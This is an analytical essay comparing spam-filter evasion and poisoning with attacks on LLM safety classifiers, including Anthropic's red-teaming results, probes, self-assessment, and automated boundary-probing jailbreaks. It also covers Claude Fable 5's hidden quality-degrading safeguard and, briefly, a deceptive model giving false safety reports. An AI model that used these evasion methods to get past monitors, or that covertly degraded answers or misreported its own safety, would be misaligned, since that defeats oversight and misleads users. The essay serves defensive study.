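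Disguising text harmed spammers' purposes far less than it harms jailbreakers'. A reader who sees "v.ia.g.ra" still knows what is for sale, and the misspelling doesn't affect the product. A jailbreaker wants the text of the answer, so any damage to that text makes it less useful. The original *Constitutional Classifiers* paper argues that this matters most for people without expertise, who can't tell which parts of an answer are wrong and need correct information at many separate steps. As an invented example, if a model gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, the whole procedure is correct about 60% of the time. If disguise lowers the figure for each step to 80%, the figure for the whole procedure falls to about 11%.

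This protection is much weaker when someone asks for a computer program, because they can run it, see whether it works and ask again. Cunningham and colleagues also worried about the wide difference between the two methods, because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less. Neither method used the kind of coded answer that makes sense only beside the prompt, so the figures don't measure how much accuracy is lost with that disguise. More capable models may also lose less accuracy than Claude Opus 4 did, or still be accurate enough to be useful after the loss.

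### Judging the question and answer together

Anthropic's first remedy was to replace the input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier. It assesses the prompt alone, as the old input classifier did. Then, as the model answers, it assesses each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and the answer so far. If it detects harmful content, the system stops the answer.

Reading the prompt and the response together helps a classifier because a jailbreaker who wants a coded answer usually has to explain the code in the prompt. A request split into pieces also often becomes recognisable once the model starts putting it back together. Spam filters had no such advantage, because people can read "v.ia.g.ra" without instructions and spammers never had to send an explanation through the filter.

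Anthropic paid people to attack the new classifier, a practice called red-teaming. Participants received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. The maximum reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the round. Cunningham and colleagues counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of the eight questions, it produced an answer that met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer.

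Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, slightly less than half as many per query. Four of the 13 strategies worked on all eight questions, and participants estimated that those four took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the two strategies against the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

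The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of seeing both sides of the exchange, because Anthropic also changed the size of the classifier. The old system used a very small model to check answers, whereas the exchange classifier used Claude Haiku 3.5 to check the whole exchange, which made it about 50% more expensive to run. Some of the improvement may come from using a better model to check answers. The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, because earlier work found that a guarded system's strength depends mainly on its classifiers.

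### A cheap first stage and a stronger second

Next, to reduce computing costs, Anthropic put a small classifier in front of a larger one. The small classifier checked every exchange and passed on only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic. Because a flag at this stage led to a second check rather than a refusal, Anthropic could set the small classifier's threshold low enough to catch nearly all of the attacks it had on file.

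The first-stage model used about a third as much compute as the second. For every 100 exchanges, the first stage therefore used as much compute as 33 checks by the larger classifier, and the second stage added about 10 checks, compared with 100 if the larger classifier had checked everything. With a newer second-stage model and more efficient software, the system reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 relative to the exchange classifier alone. Participants found vulnerabilities at about the same rate as before, although the average one took only 33 hours to find.

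However, a cascade is vulnerable to disguise because an attack that gets past the weaker classifier never reaches the stronger one. Nobody in the bounty programme found a strategy that got detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, though they needed a great deal of effort and automated tools.

### Using the protected model's own activations

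The final design replaces the small first-stage classifier with a linear probe on the protected model's activations. This saves money and also addresses the difference in reading ability between the classifier and the model. To answer a disguised request, the model has to decode it, and some trace of the meaning should appear in its activations. A probe can use that trace without having to decode the request separately.

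Training the probe required some care, because a conversation may look harmless until the moment the model reassembles a request. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe must give a score at every token. Cunningham and colleagues first averaged the score over the latest $M = 16$ tokens, so that one odd token could not set off the probe:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(w^{\top}x_{t-k} + b\right)$$

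The symbols have the same meaning as in the simple probe described earlier, and $x_t$ includes activations from all of the model's layers. The researchers then gave each position in the exchange a share of the training loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, according to

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s}}$$

Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout that paragraph, since half of the examples containing it are labelled "harmful". Under the weighting, a token that scores −3 gets about 1/400 of the weight of one that scores +3, so the probe can give the opening a low score and only the harmful part a high one. The weighting also heavily penalises confident false alarms, which matters because a single one would cut off a legitimate answer.

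On about 7,000 stored red-teaming exchanges, the probe did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the larger second-stage one, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. It also made different mistakes from these two external classifiers, whose scores on attacks agreed more closely with each other than with the probe's. Combining the probe with an external classifier therefore caught more attacks than combining the two external ones.

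In the final system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checks everything and passes on about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision on those exchanges depends on both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A disguise that lowers the external classifier's score may therefore still fail if the probe's score is high enough. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model. The table gives the red-teaming results for the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues compared.

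| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

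Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one vulnerability they found took 30 hours to discover and did not produce sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

With so few discoveries, luck could explain much of the difference between any two rows. If the first two systems were equally hard to break, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about a quarter of the time. The three later systems all examine the exchange as a whole, and together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Chance would produce such a large advantage over the first system only about one time in twenty. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions between rounds, so the figures support the claim that the newer designs are harder to break, but they give weaker support for any precise ratio.

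The evidence about the probe's resistance to disguise is weaker. The stored attacks came from people trying to beat other classifiers, and Google DeepMind's probes did little to stop adaptive attackers. Attackers can also benefit from faults unrelated to a classifier's ability to detect disguised content. In an early test of the original system, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but a software error had been releasing up to 128 tokens of each answer after the output classifier flagged it.

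### Asking the model to assess its own conversation

A probe turns the protected model's activations into a single score. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the whole model. After Claude answers a user, Anthropic's system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then writes a brief report stating whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. The report also includes a one-sentence explanation.

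The system still has in memory the intermediate results from writing the answer, so it only has to process the instruction and generate a few more tokens. A separate model of the same size would have to process the conversation from the beginning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), puts the extra computation at less than 2%. Users don't see the report, and it doesn't become part of the conversation.

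The method uses a guardrail as large as the model it protects. If Claude understood a disguised request well enough to answer it, the model assessing the request can by definition understand it too. A spam filter could not do this, because the reader able to understand a disguised message was the recipient, and asking the recipient whether it was spam meant delivering it first.

At a 1% false positive rate on Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier was a language model following written instructions, so these figures measure agreement between two AI systems rather than agreement with human reviewers. If both systems missed a disguised request, the test would count it as harmless.

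More capable models are better at self-assessment. According to Ifeng, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, again with 1% false positives. This fits the argument of *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* that detecting misuse is itself a capability, so stronger models should be better at it. Ifeng also reports that Anthropic left whole categories of misuse, such as financial fraud, out of the training data in one experiment. The model still caught at least 80% of the fraud, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of forbidden topics.

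Self-assessment is much less effective at stopping attacks as they happen. When Anthropic tested it as a live filter, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could learn from each block what to change. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background. Every night, the system groups flags by customer, and accounts with several serious flags in one day go to the safety team. Grouping the flags may also help catch people who spread a request over several conversations, which a classifier that examines one exchange at a time would miss, but only if some of the pieces look suspicious. Ifeng reports that in September 2026 the method led Anthropic to a group using its coding assistant to automate investment scams.

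The main objection to self-assessment is that the assessor may already be compromised. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a jailbreak that gets the model to answer may also affect how it then judges that answer. A small external classifier understands less, but the attacker has to fool it separately. This separation is only partial, because the external classifier still processes text the attacker wrote, and Biswas's detectors showed that a reassuring note can mislead such a classifier too. A model trained to copy a stronger model's assessments will also inherit the stronger model's blind spots, and a model that had learned to deceive its users could give false safety reports. Anthropic uses self-assessment as an additional layer and has kept its other classifiers.

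## Testing the filter to find its boundary

Attackers who can see which of their attempts a filter blocks can work out which words or disguises will get through. They learn a little about where the decision boundary lies from each verdict, even if the filter gives no score or reason. In Lowd and Meek's experiments, using about 4,000 such verdicts reduced the number of words a spammer had to add to get past the maximum entropy filter from 149 to 20.

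### What a yes-or-no verdict reveals

A single verdict shows a spammer only which side of the boundary a message is on. Suppose the filter blocks anything above 1.0 and a spam message scores 2.5. If the spammer adds a word with a weight of −0.3, the score falls to 2.2, the filter still blocks the message, and the spammer can't tell that the word helped. If the message had scored 1.1, the same word would have lowered the score to 0.8, and the message would have reached the inbox. A message just above the threshold is a good test for other words, because any word that gets it delivered must have a negative weight.

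The simulated spammer in Lowd and Meek's active attack begins by finding a message close to the filter's boundary. It starts with a legitimate message that the filter delivers and a spam message that it blocks. To turn the first into the second, it removes the legitimate message's words one at a time, then adds the spam's words one at a time, testing the result after each change until the verdict flips. The messages just before and after the flip differ by a single word, so both are usually close to the boundary.

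The spammer then adds each word in a dictionary, one at a time, to the barely blocked message and keeps the "good words" that get it delivered. In the quick version, the spammer stops after finding enough good words. In the thorough version, the spammer looks for the strongest ones by also adding a spam-like word to the message. If a good word still gets the message delivered, it must outweigh the spam-like word. Repeating this with other spam-like words narrows the list to the strongest good words.

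Lowd and Meek ran each version 100 times against each of their two Hotmail filters, using a dictionary of 23,000 words. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through, and how many test messages were needed on average to find those words.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
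| Best guess without testing | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Quick search | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Thorough search | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Most of the benefit comes from the early queries. Against the maximum entropy filter, the first 4,262 queries reduced the number of words the spammer had to add by 129, and the next 65,000 or so reduced it by only 11 more. The quick search was often faster than the averages suggest, and in over 60% of runs it found 100 good words in fewer than 1,000 queries.

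A spammer who had to guess which words to add needed more of them against the maximum entropy filter than against naive Bayes, but a spammer who could test messages needed far fewer against maximum entropy than against naive Bayes, because testing found the words with the most extreme weights. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter to keep its weights smaller, the attacks required 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many queries, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. Shrinking the weights further would have made it less accurate on ordinary mail.

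The simulated spammer took a list of 1,000 good words from the quick search and added up to 100 of them to each message, stopping as soon as the message got through. The naive Bayes filter then blocked 63% less spam than before, and the maximum entropy filter blocked 99.8% less.

Whether a spammer would test a filter this way depends on how many people it protects. Lowd and Meek thought sending 100,000 test emails was reasonable to get 10 million past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. A filter shared by millions of users is therefore a more attractive target for testing, as it was for guessing.

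### A proof for linear filters

The experiments covered only two filters, and some other filter that adds up word weights might have been much harder to probe. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, proved that none is. They gave the attacker a spam message to disguise, one example of a message the filter allows, and the right to ask for the verdict on any message. The attacker's cost $a(x)$ is the number of words by which a disguised message $x$ differs from the original spam. The attacker succeeds within a factor $k$ by finding an allowed message for which

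$$a(x) \le k \cdot \min_{x' \text{ allowed}} a(x')$$

Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can always achieve $k = 2$ against filters that record only whether each word is present. The number of queries grows polynomially with the number of words, whereas testing every combination would require twice as many queries for each additional word.

The method starts from the allowed message and makes it more like the spam. The attacker undoes any unnecessary change, and replaces any two changes with one new change if the filter still allows the result. When neither step is possible any longer, no unused change lowers the score as much as any two of the attacker's changes combined. A disguise with half as many changes or fewer therefore couldn't lower the score far enough, so even the best possible disguise must contain more than half as many.

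Lowd and Meek also tried the method on their Hotmail filters. A spammer who tested 1,000 common English words did almost as well as one who tested 23,000, so an attacker doesn't need to know which features a filter uses.

The proof doesn't apply to guardrails, because language-model classifiers don't add up fixed word weights, and an attacker can't individually set the activations that a linear probe takes as input. Attackers may still be able to find a guardrail's boundary by querying it, but no theorem of this kind caps the number of queries needed.

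### Giving spammers no feedback

All of this assumes that the spammer learns the filter's verdicts. Normally, a spammer can't see which folder a message ended up in. In a 2004 test of the filter POPFile, Graham-Cumming got around this by putting a web bug in each message, a remote image that the recipient's mail program fetches from the sender's server when it displays the message. A request for the image showed that the message had got through. Each message also contained random words, and Graham-Cumming trained a second filter on the words in the messages that got through. After 10,000 messages to a single user, this produced a small set of words that could get a spam message past POPFile.

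Graham-Cumming called the attack impractical, and a mail program that doesn't load remote images stops it completely. In 2006 he concluded that spammers must receive no feedback of any kind, and wrote that without it an active attack fails "trivially". Mail servers can also reveal the filter's verdict by returning a non-delivery notice, or an error code while the message is being sent.

That is too optimistic for a filter shared by many users, because a spammer can open an account with the same mail provider, send it test messages and check the inbox. Blocking images doesn't prevent this, since the spammer is also the recipient. The rule worked best for personal filters like POPFile, because a filter trained on the spammer's test account would have learned different words from the victim's filter.

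Another idea was to give the spammer unreliable feedback. Lowd and Meek considered a filter that sometimes returns the wrong verdict on purpose, and concluded that the attacker would just have to query it more often. If one verdict in five is wrong at random, an attacker who sends every test 15 times and goes by the majority gets the wrong result only about 0.4% of the time, while the filter misclassifies a fifth of everybody's mail. Adding errors only to messages near the boundary would do less damage, but the inconsistent verdicts would show the attacker where the boundary was. The only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining.

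These attacks were researchers' experiments, and Lowd and Meek acknowledged that real good-word attacks at the time might be less sophisticated. The history of spam is therefore only weak evidence that attackers will search systematically for a filter's boundary. But such a search is much easier against guardrails than against spam filters.

### Probing a guardrail

A jailbreaker can tell whether an attempt worked without a web bug, because the system either answers the request or refuses it, often within seconds. The jailbreaker can then rephrase and try again. The people in Talos's logs who claimed to have permission after a refusal were doing this by hand.

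*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that automated probing beat two leading classifiers using only feedback on whether each query was flagged. It took 660,000 queries and cost $330 to beat Anthropic's classifier, and took 800,000 queries and cost $210 to beat OpenAI's. The researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans.

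At those prices, a thousand queries cost between 26 and 50 cents, so money is hardly an obstacle. The exemption from bans matters much more. Suppose, hypothetically, that a classifier flags half of the queries in such a search and the company closes an account after 20 flags. Each account then lasts for about 40 queries, and the number of accounts the search consumes is

$$\frac{660{,}000 \times 0.5}{20} = 16{,}500 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{800{,}000 \times 0.5}{20} = 20{,}000$$

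An attacker who reduced the share of flagged queries to 5% would still need between 1,650 and 2,000 accounts. Getting that many would be a serious obstacle for a person working alone, though perhaps not for a criminal group that buys accounts in bulk.

*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) makes a similar calculation for somebody trying to get pornographic images past a social network's filter. Its example is X (formerly Twitter), where an account may post up to 2,400 times a day but faces suspension after about 5 to 10 violations. Existing search methods get about half of their queries flagged, so if X allows 10 violations, the account lasts for about 20 posts.

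Researchers have designed searches that trigger fewer flags but require far more queries. Salmani and colleagues describe one that makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The attacker would lose 10 accounts to flags but would need about 400 to stay within the daily posting limit. A cap on requests per account therefore makes bans harder to avoid, because triggering fewer flags takes more queries, which the cap restricts.

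With account limits, random verdicts also force an attacker to use more accounts, 15 times as many if every query has to be repeated 15 times. But a company that tries to refuse only 0.1% of ordinary conversations can't randomly block requests, and it can't randomly allow requests about biological weapons either.

Bans also have false positives. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, an innocent customer collects 20 flags after about 20,000 requests, which a business that runs a language model automatically could send in a day. Banning users after a fixed number of flags would therefore eventually ban every heavy user. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes investigating patterns of violations before taking measures against an account. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports 52,000 appeals by banned users between July and December 2025, of which 1,700 (about 3%) succeeded. The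 low rate may mean that most bans were correct or that reviewers were reluctant to reverse them, and it excludes wrongly banned users who never appealed.

The company can also search for weaknesses before attackers do, with as many queries as it likes and no risk of being banned. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all of its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers since April. Developers of spam filters could also have simulated attacks, as Lowd and Meek did, but an attacker with a free test account could do nearly as well. A company that limits accounts effectively can search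 far more thoroughly than an outsider.

### Detection across many requests

Someone searching for a filter's boundary sends many similar requests, choosing each one based on the last verdict. Stateful detection looks for this pattern instead of judging each request alone. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, where an attacker repeatedly makes slight changes to a picture until the classifier mislabels it.

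*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes how stateful detection systems developed. An early one compared each query only with others from the same account, so an attacker could defeat it by using several accounts. A later system, Blacklight, computes short fingerprints of each query and compares them with those from all users, so using several accounts no longer hides an attack by itself. But innocent queries can also resemble each other, as successive images from a security camera do. An attacker can also change a picture's fingerprints while keeping the important part of the picture the same, and Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight with a simple version of this method.

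Lee and colleagues' system first looks for groups of similar queries by comparing randomly chosen parts of them, and it keeps the choices secret so that an attacker can't design queries around them. It then examines the scores the classifier gave to those queries over time. An attacker chooses each query based on the previous result, so the scores depend on one another, which should not happen with innocent queries that resemble each other, such as successive camera images. In tests on mixtures of innocent and hostile queries, the system detected up to 100% of attacks and raised false alarms in at most 6% of cases. Lee and colleagues give figures of 97% and 42% for other leading systems.

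A 6% false positive rate is still high if attacks are rare. If one in every thousand sequences of queries were an attack, the system would raise about 60 false alarms for each attack. That may be good enough to choose which accounts to review, but not to ban anyone automatically.

Text may be harder still, because many businesses send the same prompt thousands of times with different customer records, and similarity alone would flag them constantly. Examining how the scores change over time would help distinguish these businesses from attackers, because they don't choose the next record based on the last verdict. It would help less with a user who has a harmless request blocked by the guardrail and rewords it until it gets through. That user is also searching for the boundary, and looks much like an attacker for the first few attempts.

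Detecting misuse across requests also requires the AI company to keep the requests for a while, and some customers object to this. Banks, law firms and hospitals often want zero data retention, under which the company deletes their data immediately. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that Anthropic's older safeguards for such customers screened each request separately. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) argues that this is no longer sufficient, because sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks in different sessions and accounts. Anthropic had therefore begun keeping data for 30 days when it released Claude Fable 5, but many customers in regulated industries found the model difficult to use under that policy.

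Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November 2026, is Anthropic's compromise. Customers store their prompts and answers in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems analyse a moving window of this traffic for signs of stolen customer login details and of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. If the systems find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. It contains no prompts or answers, and Anthropic's staff don't review the conversations. According to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*, OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, the month before Anthropic announced its own.

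This arrangement works well against an intruder who uses a company's stolen credentials, or an employee who misuses the company's access. Pogorelec mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Each request in such an operation may look harmless on its own, but the victim's security team is well placed to recognise that nobody in the company sent it. That team would be no help if the customer itself were the attacker, because the warning would go to the people it was about.

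It is also unclear how well Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would detect a search spread over many accounts. In the hypothetical search above, each account sends only 40 queries, and the pattern becomes obvious only when thousands of accounts are compared. That comparison is possible if one company holds all the data, as in Blacklight's shared database, but harder if each customer's records are stored separately under separate keys. In its announcement, Anthropic mentions correlating data across accounts but doesn't explain whether this extends across different customers, and it gives no detection or false positive rates. An attacker with many individual accounts wouldn't be using a service for large organisations anyway. The attacker's main obstacles would be opening the accounts and hiding from the company that the same person controls them.

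### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic tried the remedy that Graham-Cumming had recommended for spam, which was to withhold the filter's verdict. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a public version of a powerful model that it otherwise offered only to selected partners, as Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had new classifiers for requests related to hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. When a classifier flagged a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user received a notice. This fallback is less disruptive than a refusal, but the notice gives an attacker the same yes-or-no feedback.

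Another new safeguard was applied without users being told. It covered requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the release, quotes the original policy in full. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective by changing the prompt, altering the model's activations or using a version with a little extra training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The launch announcement did not mention the policy, which appeared only in the 319-page system card, which describes the model's safety tests.

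Protests began within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected several in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, found it "appalling" to be underhandedly denied access to the best tools for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic could still use the model for the research it was hindering elsewhere, so the technology would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help.

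Some of these objections are to the restriction itself and would apply equally to an open refusal. The essay separates them from the objections to secrecy, and also gives the best argument for secrecy, which is that automated jailbreaking methods need feedback on whether each attempt worked. A program can easily recognise a notice, but has much more trouble recognising an answer that is slightly worse than it could have been.

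But the same secrecy prevents honest users from noticing false positives. According to the essay, Anthropic's classifiers had become more precise over the years partly because users complained about harmless requests being blocked. Users can't complain about a block they don't know about, and Anthropic could have extended a hidden safeguard to more topics without outsiders noticing. The essay also describes safety researchers who couldn't tell whether their projects would trigger the safeguard, so they were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. The safeguard was meant for 0.03% of traffic, but it cast doubt on the answers that a much larger group received.

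Anthropic apologised the next day and said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests about hacking and biology already did. Software that accesses the model directly would receive a reason for each refusal, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The restriction remained, and Anthropic now also justified it on national security grounds, saying that foreign adversaries might use Claude to improve their own chips. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the switch to a visible fallback on June 11.

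*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Making them robust takes time. A hidden safeguard could have a narrower target, so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few false positives. After reversing the policy, Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

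Visible verdicts lead to more false positives because of the way a threshold works. Suppose a hidden classifier blocks requests that score above 5. Once attackers can see its verdicts, they learn to rephrase their requests to score 2 points lower. To keep catching them, the company has to block everything above 3, including harmless requests that score between 3 and 5. A better classifier could avoid some of these false positives, but Anthropic had chosen secrecy partly because it didn't want to wait for one.

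A commenter on the essay reported that Fable 5 had already fallen back to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The work was good enough that the commenter would have missed the switch without the notification. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that the visible classifier was catching legitimate research and that a hidden reduction in quality could go undetected.

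The hidden safeguard lasted about two days at most, so nobody found out how well it would resist a determined attacker. Another commenter predicted that a state-backed group would study the pattern of weak answers for a few hours and then treat them like refusals. A reply questioned this, because someone who has never seen the model at full strength has nothing to compare its answers with. The attacker's chances probably depend on whether the task has an objective test, such as how fast a program runs. With such a test, the attacker can measure the quality of many answers and average the results, so a hidden reduction in quality mainly forces the attacker to send more queries, as Lowd and Meek's random verdicts do. Without one, secrecy offers more protection, but honest users are also less likely to notice that something is wrong.

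Anthropic didn't use hidden safeguards against hacking, even though they may be harder to beat. With a hidden safeguard, Fable 5 could have pretended to look for vulnerabilities in a system and reported that it had found none. One good reason to avoid this is that people who protect computer systems make the same requests as attackers. A company that received a deliberately weak answer about its own server might conclude that the server was safe. With a visible fallback, the company would know to look for help elsewhere. Visible safeguards can also be strong, since Anthropic's system card describes the openly announced cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

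### Who can keep a verdict secret

A mail provider can hide its verdict from the sender without hiding it from the recipient. The recipient can open the spam folder and rescue a legitimate message, while the spammer learns nothing without a test account. With a jailbreak, the sender is also the recipient, so a company could follow Graham-Cumming's rule only by secretly giving bad answers to any honest users it mistakes for attackers. The rule is therefore mostly unusable against jailbreaks, since the reaction to Fable 5 suggests that customers won't accept this.

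In a prompt injection, as in spam, the attacker and the user are different people. If a classifier finds a planted instruction in a web page, the assistant can warn the user without alerting the attacker. The attacker may still learn that an instruction worked if it makes the assistant visit an address the attacker controls, as with a web bug in an email. Restricting which addresses an assistant may contact would prevent this, much as blocking remote images did for email. Even then, the attacker can open an account with the same assistant and test instructions there, as a spammer could with Hotmail.

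Against jailbreaks, a company can still keep its monitoring secret. For example, users don't see the self-assessments that Claude writes about its conversations, and Anthropic reviews the flags later. If a ban follows hours after a long series of requests, the attacker learns that they were detected but not which request triggered the ban. Lee and colleagues' secret random choices have a similar purpose. Neither method makes the answers worse for other users. But the attacker still sees every immediate refusal, so secrecy helps only if the company can close accounts faster than the attacker can replace them.

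## Poisoning the data the filter learns from

Most spam filters keep learning from new mail, and spammers write a large share of that mail, so they can try to teach the filter something false. This is called poisoning, and unlike testing messages against a filter, it changes the filter itself. The obvious method is to mislabel mail, for example by opening an account and marking one's own spam as "not spam". Poisoning can also work when every label is correct. If enough spam contains the word "invoice", a filter that counts words will learn that "invoice" is a sign of spam and may start blocking real invoices.

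### How SpamBayes scores a word

Nelson and colleagues tested whether correctly labelled emails could poison SpamBayes. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, perhaps every week, on all the mail its members receive. The attacker can write anything in the body of an email but has little control over the headers, and the organisation always labels the attacker's mail as spam.

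SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a raw score

$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

where $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers of each that contain the word. A word that has appeared only in legitimate mail scores 0, and one that has appeared only in spam scores 1. Because a word seen once or twice is weak evidence, SpamBayes then mixes the raw score with a preset value $x$:

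$$f(w) = \frac{s\,x + N(w)\,P_S(w)}{s + N(w)}$$

Here $N(w)$ is the number of training messages that contain the word, and $s$ determines how many such messages it takes to outweigh the preset value. SpamBayes scores a message by combining the scores of up to 150 of its words, those furthest from 0.5.

An invented example shows where this is weak. Suppose a training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and three words are each ten times as common in the legitimate mail as in the spam. The attacker then sends 101 spam messages containing all three words. The scores change as follows if we ignore the preset value.

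| Messages containing the word before the attack | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 legitimate, 100 spam | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 50 legitimate, 5 spam | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| 10 legitimate, 1 spam | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The most common word still counts as innocent, but the other two have become signs of spam. Most of a person's distinctive vocabulary, such as colleagues' names and technical terms, is fairly rare, like those two words. Paul Graham expected that vocabulary to protect users from good-word attacks. But a filter has few examples of each rare word to learn from, so a little poisoned data is enough to reverse what it has learned.

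### The dictionary attack

In SpamBayes, adding a word to an attack message doesn't weaken the effect of the words already in it. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail therefore does best by including every word the victim might receive. Nelson and colleagues called this a dictionary attack. One version used an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and another used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet forum posts. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings.

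Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. When they added 101 attack messages built from the Usenet list, about 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The researchers judged that most users would gain nothing from keeping such a filter. If users switched it off, they would see spam again, and the spammer would benefit.

The attack was less subtle than the 1% figure suggests. With 204 messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as the original 10,000 messages. At 101 messages, it would have supplied roughly three quarters of all the words in the training set. Each attack message was about 300 times as long as an ordinary one, so a simple length limit would have kept them out. Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could adapt to such a check, but they didn't test an adapted attack.

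### The focused attack

An attacker who knows more about the victim can send much shorter messages. Suppose a company is bidding for a contract and wants its customer to miss a rival's bid. It sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its staff. Once the customer's filter has learned from this spam, it may put the rival's bid in the spam folder. Nelson and colleagues called this a focused attack.

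The researchers tested the attack on 20 legitimate emails, one at a time, against a filter trained on 5,000 messages. When the attacker sent 300 messages and guessed only 30% of the words in the target email, the filter changed its verdict on 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With only 100 attack messages, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time, even when the attacker guessed half of the words correctly.

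Partial knowledge is enough because the words the attacker guesses become much more suspicious, while the words the attacker misses become only slightly less so. The attack still works only if 100 or more odd messages reach one organisation before the bid does and nobody removes them from the training data.

### Rejecting harmful training data

Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence, Reject On Negative Impact, which tests how each message would affect the filter before the filter learns from it. It trains one small filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the message being tested, then compares their mistakes on 50 other messages. It does this with five random samples and discards the message if it adds too many mistakes on average.

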